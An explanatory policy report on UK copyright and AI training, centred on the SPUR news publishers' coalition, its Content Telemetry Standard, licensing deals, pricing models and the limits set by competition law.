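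OpenAI also argued that broad exceptions do not hurt creators. It pointed out that Japan's music and animation industries had kept growing after the country introduced its exception in 2019, and that America's creative industries were growing too. But these industries might have grown faster without the exceptions, or grown for unrelated reasons. Growth in Japanese animation is also weak evidence about newspapers, which can lose a reader each time a chatbot summarises a story.

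The Lords committee questioned the industry's claims for a commercial exception and thought that weakening copyright would be a "poor bet", according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords urges UK government to protect IP against AI misuse*.

### Who could afford the licences?

OpenAI warned that compulsory licensing would help the largest technology companies, which can afford to pay and already own a lot of data. Some also own copyright in games and television programmes, which they could refuse to license to competitors. OpenAI counted itself among the "medium-sized challenger companies" that would suffer, although it has a $500 billion infrastructure plan.

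The argument is much stronger for an actual start-up. RAi UK (2025), a publicly funded research programme on responsible AI, warned that strict copyright law without balanced exceptions could favour large technology and media companies. Its researchers also criticised a broad opt-out, so their position differed from the industry's.

*Copyright and AI* (2025), from the Glasgow copyright research centre CREATe, suggested a way to reduce the cost for start-ups. It argued that an opt-out would itself raise costs and make it harder for new companies to enter the market. It proposed keeping copyright owners' permission as the default, but widening the research exception to cover all research before a product goes on sale. A London start-up could then test a financial chatbot on the Financial Times's archive for free, and would need a licence only if the chatbot worked well enough to sell. Publishers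 would probably worry about companies that stayed in the research stage for years.

Matt Rogerson of the Financial Times had instead proposed to MPs that small AI companies could buy collective licences. Google thought such licences would be extremely difficult for AI training because they would have to cover so many kinds of works and rights, and because the copyright status of most web pages is unknown. Unknown copyright status is a serious problem for a licence covering the whole web, but much less so for one covering a few hundred newspapers, because newspapers know what their own staff wrote.

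Finally, OpenAI argued that option 3 might leave people in the UK with "less capable models" than people in other countries, because repeated checks for new opt-outs would slow down updates. The EU has had a similar opt-out since 2019, and the largest developers still sell their products there. The warning is more plausible for option 1, which would have covered models trained abroad.

### The Lisbon Council study

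*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), published by the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank, estimates that a copyright exception with an opt-out would add €942 billion to EU GDP by 2035, compared with a system in which AI companies need permission first. An exception with no opt-out would add €1.2 trillion, so letting copyright owners opt out would reduce the gain by €258 billion.

Meta funded the six-month research project behind the study and would benefit from the policy that Biga, an economist in Krakow, recommends. The funding does not make his estimate wrong, and he takes sole responsibility for any errors, but the assumptions deserve a close look. So does publishers' research, including the licensing review that the NMA helped to commission.

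Biga compares the opt-out with a permission system, and the main assumption is that this system "would substantially slow down" AI development. If it slowed AI only a little, because companies bought licences or trained elsewhere, the €942 billion figure would be smaller. The figure is therefore only as reliable as the estimate of the slowdown, which publishers and AI companies dispute.

By the study's own figures, an unlimited exception would be better for growth than the opt-out. Biga prefers the opt-out among systems that respect creators' rights, which is a judgement about fairness as well as an economic finding. He acknowledges that easier access for AI companies means smaller direct benefits for data owners.

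He wants the EU to keep its opt-out partly because AI companies have already invested on the basis of the current rules. That argument is less useful in the UK, where the current rules generally require permission for commercial training, so a concern for stability would favour keeping that requirement.

The study covers only training, not the use that worries news publishers most. It gives ministers a reason to take the cost of licensing seriously, but no figure they could apply to the UK.

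### What the founders have sold

The Financial Times signed a deal with OpenAI in April 2024, and the Guardian followed in February 2025, less than two weeks before it carried the "Make It Fair" front page. Both also have paid agreements with Google covering how its AI products display their work.

Companies can sign these agreements without accepting publishers' view of the law. When Google announced its deals in December 2025, it said it was paying for "extended display rights" and for ways of delivering content, and did not call the agreements licences. Carter told peers that Google would pay for archives or other material it could not otherwise get, but not to train on freely available web pages. "We don't believe that we need a licence to train," she said, "but we are doing licences for access."

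Anyone can read the Guardian's website for free, so AI companies didn't need to pay it to get past a paywall. They may have paid instead for the right to show its journalism at greater length, a more convenient supply of articles, or less risk of a lawsuit.

Buttle thinks the last of these matters. He worked on the Financial Times's agreement with OpenAI, and told Langer that early deals like it were not built around data on how AI companies used the articles. He described OpenAI's deal with the French newspaper Le Monde as "risk mitigation", a payment to a publisher that might otherwise sue. He also said OpenAI would use Le Monde's work with or without a deal. Buttle has an interest in persuading publishers to join SPUR, but his account fits Google's insistence that it does not need permission to train.

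Le Monde's chief executive, Louis Dreyfus, sees less need for a coalition. His newspaper has deals with OpenAI, Perplexity and Meta that guarantee minimum payments, and he asked in June how SPUR could help a publisher that already negotiates directly with AI companies. Douglas McCabe, the Guardian's head of strategy, answered that SPUR's founders were "organisations that can get deals" and wanted a standard for the whole industry, as Press Gazette reported.

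That was not true of all five. The BBC and the Telegraph had no such deals when Tobitt reported the launch, and it is unclear whether either has signed one since. A publisher may have no deal because nobody has made an offer or because it has turned one down.

### The BBC and Perplexity

In June 2025 the BBC threatened an AI company with legal action for the first time. It wrote to Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, accusing it of reproducing BBC journalism word for word. The BBC demanded that Perplexity stop scraping its websites, delete the BBC material it held and propose compensation, and said it might otherwise seek an injunction.

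Perplexity called the BBC's claims manipulative and opportunistic. It said the BBC misunderstood technology, the internet and intellectual property law, and accused the broadcaster of trying to protect Google's monopoly. The accusation about Google did not address whether Perplexity had copied the articles.

The BBC's dispute with Perplexity was mainly about retrieving news and using it in answers, where a British publisher's legal position is stronger than it is on AI training done abroad. A judgment could have helped settle whether a chatbot operator needs a licence to fetch and repeat news. It is unclear whether the BBC took the matter further. The New York Times sued Perplexity in December 2025, but in the United States.

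### Do the deals show that the law works?

By October 2026 OpenAI had signed about 20 deals with publishers and faced about as many lawsuits, according to Tobitt. AI companies can cite the deals as evidence that a market is developing without new legislation. OpenAI argues that such deals would continue even under a broad copyright exception, because companies still want archives and closer cooperation on news. Publishers reply that they would be competing with free copies of their own articles.

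The deals are better evidence about large publishers than about the market as a whole. Madhav Chinnappa, who used to work on news partnerships at Google, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI seemed to be signing one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher, and that Google was signing a few more. The UK is an exception to OpenAI's pattern, since the company has agreements with at least two newspapers there. Lisa Nandy, then the culture secretary, told peers that the deals worked "very well for the bigger players" but not necessarily for smaller ones.

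When SPUR launched, Microsoft was piloting a marketplace where publishers could offer articles to AI companies on standard terms, and Amazon was planning something similar. Small publishers may do better in a marketplace than by negotiating with each company, because joining should cost much less than hiring lawyers to negotiate a contract. AI companies would also find it easier to buy from hundreds of publishers at once. SPUR wanted to influence how these marketplaces charge, because the companies running them could otherwise set the terms themselves.

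AI companies still do not have to buy from a marketplace. One that can get the weekly paper's council reports for free from a scraping service will pay for them only if it worries about being sued or values a reliable supply. The Financial Times can make a credible legal threat, so existing law probably helps it to negotiate. The weekly paper has the same legal rights, but OpenAI has little reason to expect a lawsuit from it.

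## Can SPUR's standards work without new law?

SPUR's standards could make licensing cheaper and easier for AI companies that are already willing to pay. They probably can't do much to make other companies pay, because compliance is voluntary and a company can often find similar news for free. No large AI company appears to have adopted SPUR's first standard by early December 2026, although the coalition had released it only two months earlier.

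### From five members to more than 80

| Date in 2026 | Who joined | Reported total |
|---|---|---|
| February | The five original founders | 5 |
| May | Mediahuis, as the sixth founding member | 6 |
| June | 30 organisations, with CMA Media as a founding member | 36 |
| July | The Associated Press, as a founding member | About 37 |
| August | No announcement | Almost 60 |
| October | More than 40 organisations, including The New York Times, Agence France-Presse and The Economist | 76, or more than 80 |
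| November | DMGT, owner of the Daily Mail, on the board | — |

The reported membership totals don't quite add up. The Independent Media Association put membership at almost 60 in August, so 40 more in October should have made about 100. The Straits Times reported more than 80 members in over 20 countries, while Sweeting (2026), in *Controlling the Machines*, counted 76. SPUR's August figure may have included organisations that it did not announce until October.

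The growth still surprised some people. Sweeting, who writes about rights and technology, had been sceptical in March because all five members were British and SPUR seemed to duplicate existing projects. Tobitt (2026) reported on 11 May, in *Mediahuis joins ‘NATO for news’ AI licensing group SPUR*, that Mediahuis was the first to join from abroad. The two news agencies may matter more than two typical members would, because they sell articles to publishers worldwide and licensing is the Associated Press's main business.

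The board is less international than the membership. Six of the eight organisations on Owen's November list are based in Britain. CMA Media is not on the list, although SPUR announced in June that the French group was joining at board level.

Louis Dreyfus of Le Monde, which has its own deals with AI companies, has given the clearest reason for a publisher to stay out. Langer reported that he asked why it should join just to "be on the passenger seat and pay fees". Reach, which publishes the Mirror and the Express, was more interested. Its chief executive told staff in March that it was talking to SPUR and similar American groups, according to Press Gazette's *UK news giants form NATO for news group to defend against AI*. It is unclear whether Reach has since joined. The Times is not a founding member, although Digiday and Abu-Fadel both mistakenly listed it instead of the Telegraph.

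CJR asked whether SPUR should admit everyone who applies. Its examples were The Washington Post, which belongs to Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and CBS News, whose owner's family fortune also comes partly from technology. The SPUR Coalition says membership is open to organisations "whose primary activity is the creation of original journalism", which would exclude neither.

### What an AI company would report

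SPUR released version 1.0 of its Content Telemetry Standard on 2 October. Telemetry here means automatic reports about how software is using something. Suppose someone asks a chatbot what the water company's directors had known, and its software finds the Financial Times's investigation. An AI company that followed the standard in full could report up to five events:

1. **Retrieved:** The software gets the article, either from the newspaper's website or from a stored copy.
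2. **Grounded:** It puts the text into the material that the model uses to write its answer.
3. **Cited:** The answer refers to the article.
4. **Presented:** The user sees the article in some form, such as an excerpt or a card beside the answer.
5. **Engaged:** The user does something with it, such as clicking the link or copying a passage.

Many articles would not go through all five events. The software might retrieve the investigation and discard it, or use it without citing it. The events don't include training, so the newspaper would not learn from these reports whether a company had trained a model on its archive.

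Each report is a short structured message. OpenAttribution, a project with a closely related specification, defines many of the same terms in its *Glossary*. In that style, an invented and simplified report about the investigation might look like this:

```
{
  "type": "content_grounded",
  "content_url": "https://example.com/investigations/water",
  "cached": true
}
```

The first line inside the brackets gives the event and the second identifies the article. The third shows that the software used a stored copy, so the newspaper's server would not have recorded a visit.

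The SPUR Coalition's *SPUR Content Telemetry Profile* set out draft rules for compliance in June. An AI company would have to report each event separately and in real time, to an internet address chosen by the publisher. An intermediary could receive all the reports and show each publisher only its own. For example, the Financial Times could see how often a chatbot used its investigation, but not how often the chatbot used the Guardian's.

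A company can comply with the draft at any level of reporting. OpenAttribution defines the lowest level as covering only retrieval, which would give a publisher little more information than its server logs do. A publisher that wanted reports on grounding would have to require them in a licence. The standard provides a common way to send reports, but the obligation to send them has to come from a contract, so an AI company that refuses to sign one does not have to send them.

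Users' privacy also limits what publishers can learn. In OpenAttribution's version, a company can share the full question and answer, a summary, a general category of question or only the article involved. Sharing only the article would be enough to calculate a payment, but the Financial Times would not learn whether people were asking about the directors or the state of the pipes, which publishers would also find useful. SPUR strengthened the privacy protections after its consultation and extended the standard to images, video and audio.

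### How could publishers check the reports?

A publisher can check a retrieval against its own server logs, at least when the software visited its website. Langer points out that only the AI company can observe the other four events, and that it would also have to pay. Digital signatures can prove which company sent a report, but not that the report is true or that the company reported everything.

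OpenAttribution's glossary describes two partial checks. An AI company can attach an identifier to its request for a page, so the publisher can match the visit to a later report. It can also add a code to the link in an answer, which lets the publisher connect a click with the chatbot session it came from. Both checks need the AI company's cooperation, and neither would reveal an answer that used the investigation without linking to it.

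A publisher could test some of this by asking a chatbot several hundred questions about its recent exclusives and checking whether the chatbot's citations appeared in the reports. If many were missing, the publisher would have grounds to complain, but it still couldn't tell how often the chatbot had read an article without citing it.

David Buttle of SPUR told Langer that publishers should negotiate the right to audit AI companies and let intermediaries do the checking. He compared licensing with online advertising, where fraud was rampant until independent verification became normal. But advertisers could refuse to pay for advertisements they couldn't verify. Publishers have less leverage because they are the sellers and the AI company may already have their content.

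SPUR has not settled how checking will work. Abu-Fadel reported that its technical committee was due to meet for the first time on 15 October to discuss "auditing and evidencing". TollBit, Redpine and MonetizationOS, three smaller companies that connect publishers with AI developers, say they plan to build the standard into their products. That could help test the standard, but the AI services that use the articles would still have to supply the events.

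### Really Simple Licensing

Publishers use Really Simple Licensing (RSL) at an earlier stage, to state on their websites, in a form software can read, what AI companies may do with their work and on what terms. Press Gazette reported that some 1,500 media organisations had endorsed it by the time SPUR launched. IAB Tech Lab, the advertising industry's standards body, takes a third approach, with a protocol that would require AI companies to have a commercial agreement before they crawl anything, according to PPC Land's *IAB Tech Lab's CoMP spec forces LLMs to pay before they crawl* (2026).

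| | Really Simple Licensing | IAB Tech Lab's protocol | SPUR's telemetry standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Before use | Before crawling | During and after use |
| What it does | States the publisher's terms | Connects access to an agreement | Reports what the AI service did |
| What it leaves open | Whether the AI company obeyed | What happened to the copy afterwards | Whether the report is accurate |

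RSL and SPUR's standard are designed to work together. The Financial Times could use RSL to let a chatbot retrieve its investigations for a fee, on condition that the operator uses SPUR's format to report each time the chatbot draws on them for an answer. A company that ignored the terms would send no reports, and the newspaper would again have to rely on copyright law.

SPUR's standards and RSL differ more in the organisations behind them than in their technology. The RSL Collective, a non-profit collective rights organisation, develops RSL and can offer licences for many publishers together, while SPUR leaves licensing to its members. A publisher can support both, as the Associated Press does.

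### Pay-per-crawl and pay-per-inference

SPUR's reports could support several ways of charging. For example, the Financial Times could charge an AI company 5p each time its software fetches the water investigation, or half a penny each time it uses the article in an answer. These prices are invented, and real ones could be very different.

| What the AI company does | Pay-per-crawl | Pay-per-inference |
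|---|---|---|
| Fetches the article once and uses the copy in 10,000 answers | 5p | £50 |
| Fetches it again for each of 1,000 answers | £50 | £5 |
| Fetches it 40 times to look for updates and uses it in 200 answers | £2 | £1 |
| Fetches it once for training and never retrieves it | 5p | Nothing, unless the licence also charges for training |

One crawl costs as much as ten answers, so pay-per-inference earns a publisher more when the AI company uses each fetched copy more than ten times. The company would usually use a popular investigation that often if it stored the copy, but probably not a council report that interests six people.

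The AI company would change its behaviour in response to the charges, though. In the second row, it could cut its bill from £50 to 5p by storing the first copy and reusing it. The newspaper could limit how long a copy may be stored. If the licence required a new fetch every hour, a week of continuous use would take 168 crawls and cost £8.40. Under pay-per-inference, storing the article would not reduce the company's licence bill, but the company would have a reason to use free articles instead or to under-report its use.

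A publisher can count crawls itself if crawlers identify themselves accurately. Pay-per-inference depends on how often an AI system draws on the publisher's articles to answer users (grounding), which only the AI company can see. Charging for citations would be easier to check, but an AI company could then reduce its bill by using articles without crediting them. A publisher that distrusts the AI company's usage reports might reasonably choose pay-per-crawl and accept less money for its most popular work.

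Besides these two methods, IAB Tech Lab wants to support payments based on outcomes, according to MediaPost's *The New Deal*. The New York Times or the BBC might instead prefer a fixed annual fee, which would be easier to budget for and would not depend on counting anything.

### What standards can do on their own

A common format would remove much duplicated work. If 80 publishers each agreed a different reporting format with each of five AI companies, they could have 400 arrangements to build and maintain. With one standard, each of the 85 organisations could build its part once. This would matter most to AI companies that want news from many publishers and find separate negotiations too slow.

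SPUR has also moved faster than the government. It went from a public draft to a finished standard in less than four months, while ministers had spent nearly two years considering transparency without deciding whether to legislate. And a contract can require reports from a company that runs its chatbot in Virginia, where British copyright law generally doesn't apply. But the standard only works if companies use it, and SPUR has made much less visible progress on that.

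Buttle expects AI companies to accept the standards for commercial reasons. He told Langer that a company unwilling to share usage data would be "unlikely to be able to access the most valuable IP on the internet". This assumes that publishers can block that company's access. Sweeting's comparison with DVDs suggests why that is difficult. Hollywood studios controlled the encryption on their discs, so manufacturers had to accept the studios' licence if they wanted their players to show films. People soon cracked the encryption, but ordinary manufacturers still needed the licence to sell their machines. News publishers have no equivalent technical control, and AI companies built their products before publishers had agreed any standard.

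There is some evidence that AI services respect publishers' signals when the signals name the right crawler. OpenAttribution examined 24,127 citations from four AI providers in May 2026. Of these, 7.8% came from websites whose robots.txt files blocked the provider's training crawler, but only 2.1% from sites that blocked its live-search crawler. Much of the apparent non-compliance therefore came from publishers blocking one crawler but not the other. The audit could count only articles that the chatbots cited, so it provides little evidence about hidden crawlers or uncredited use.

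SPUR is also trying to make scraping harder. Some members have tested their own sites by attacking them as a scraper would, and Buttle told Digiday that SPUR planned to publish a version of the findings. Better defences would make it harder to take articles for free, which might make a licence more attractive, but they would not help much against screenshots or copies on other websites.

The supply of substitutes is a bigger problem. If the Financial Times refuses to license a routine story about interest rates, a chatbot can use many others. The newspaper has more bargaining power over the water investigation, which nobody else has, but only until rivals repeat the facts. SPUR's two international news agencies should make routine news somewhat harder to replace, provided the agencies' customers also restrict access to the copies on their own sites.

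Buttle himself thinks a court could change the market faster than a standard could. He told Langer that an American ruling against unlicensed retrieval-augmented generation was "likely to force a licensing market into existence". Sweeting also names legal liability as a possible incentive, citing Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors. If they are right, SPUR can help publishers use the bargaining power the law gives them, but can add only a little to it.

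Other publishers' organisations evidently also did not expect a voluntary standard to be enough. In late October seven trade bodies asked the EU and Canada to commit to supporting independent media and journalism. *Seven publisher groups ask EU, Canada to act on AI search summaries* (Rijo, 2026) reported that SPUR's standard also had backing as part of that push.

### How far can publishers bargain together?

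Competition law limits the most obvious way for SPUR to gain power. The Competition Act 1998 prohibits agreements between businesses that restrict competition in the UK, but exempts those that bring sufficient benefits and meet strict conditions. It has no general exception for sellers who face a much larger buyer. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company that breaks the prohibition up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

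If SPUR's members agreed to charge at least half a penny per answer, they would probably be fixing prices. If they agreed not to license anything to OpenAI until it adopted the standard, that could be an unlawful boycott. Digiday described SPUR's logic as dozens of publishers "moving in lockstep on blocks, telemetry and licensing standards". Coordinated blocking is the part most likely to cause legal trouble. Slade's "NATO for news" refers to an alliance that promises collective defence, but publishers could not safely copy that by all cutting off the same AI company.

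Under competition law, writing a technical standard is much safer than recommending a price, especially if anyone can help write the standard and nobody has to use it. SPUR published its draft for open comment and leaves members free to make their own deals. It has not said publicly whether competition law is the reason. Recommending that publishers charge per answer would be riskier than defining what an answer is, though still far safer than recommending a price.

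Members also have to be careful about what they tell one another. The Financial Times and the Guardian both have agreements with OpenAI, and telling other members, such as the Telegraph, what they were paid could make it easier for competitors to coordinate prices. Because SPUR has members in more than 20 countries, it has to consider American and European competition law as well.

Publishers can sometimes lawfully license their work together, as they already do through the Newspaper Licensing Agency. The Copyright Tribunal can review the terms of such schemes. A collective licence for AI would need similar safeguards, and SPUR would have to become a different kind of organisation to offer one.

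Competition law can also help publishers. Rijo reports that in July 2026 the French competition authority ordered Meta to resume good-faith negotiations with publishers and hand over data about payment within 15 days. French publishers had asked the authority to act. SPUR needs AI companies to share information voluntarily, but a regulator can demand it from a company that would never do so.

### What small publishers would gain

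SPUR is no longer limited to large newsrooms. According to *AI doesn't adhere to borders* (Granger, 2026), its October intake included Blog Preston, a local news site, and the Independent Community News Network, which represents 120 small publishers. They can comment on standards alongside the BBC and The New York Times, but the founding members hold the board seats.

A common standard could save small publishers the cost of designing their own, but it would not make their articles valuable to AI companies. Suppose the weekly paper with four staff publishes 40 articles a week, and a chatbot uses each of them in 30 answers. At an invented price of half a penny an answer, the paper would earn £6 a week, which is too little to pay someone to read the usage reports, let alone audit them.

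Small publishers therefore need an intermediary that can handle payments and checking for hundreds of titles. SPUR's common format would make that service cheaper to run. A collective licence might help small publishers more, because they would not have to negotiate separately, but they would have to get it from an organisation such as the RSL Collective.

### How each legal outcome would change SPUR's position

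| Legal outcome | What an AI company would face if it refused a licence | Likely effect on SPUR's bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| Current law | A possible claim over copying in the UK, but little risk under UK law from training abroad | Some power over retrieval, much less over training |
| Exception with an opt-out | No claim over articles whose owners had not opted out | Weaker, because AI companies would have more free substitutes |
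| Transparency duty alongside current law | The same copyright risks, with more evidence available to publishers | Stronger, especially if the duty covered retrieval |

Under current law, SPUR can offer AI companies a simpler way to avoid a dispute. This is most useful to companies that retrieve articles on British servers.

An opt-out exception would make SPUR's technical work more important but its members' journalism harder to sell. Publishers would need a reliable opt-out signal to keep their legal rights, and SPUR could help them agree on one. But members would compete with free articles from everyone who had not opted out. The Financial Times could therefore still charge for its exclusives but would struggle to charge much for routine news.

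How a transparency duty would help depends on what it covered. Damian Hinds's bill on crawlers would make pay-per-crawl easier to enforce. Pay-per-inference needs disclosure about grounding, which neither his bill nor a list of training material would provide.

Parliament could specify what AI companies must disclose and let them choose the format, whether SPUR's existing standard or another. Sweeting notes that attempts to mandate particular technical standards have a poor record, and a law that named one could quickly become outdated. Parliament could also let a regulator inspect the companies' records. If an AI company reported using the water investigation in 8,000 answers when the true figure was 10,000, the Financial Times would probably never know, but the regulator could find out.
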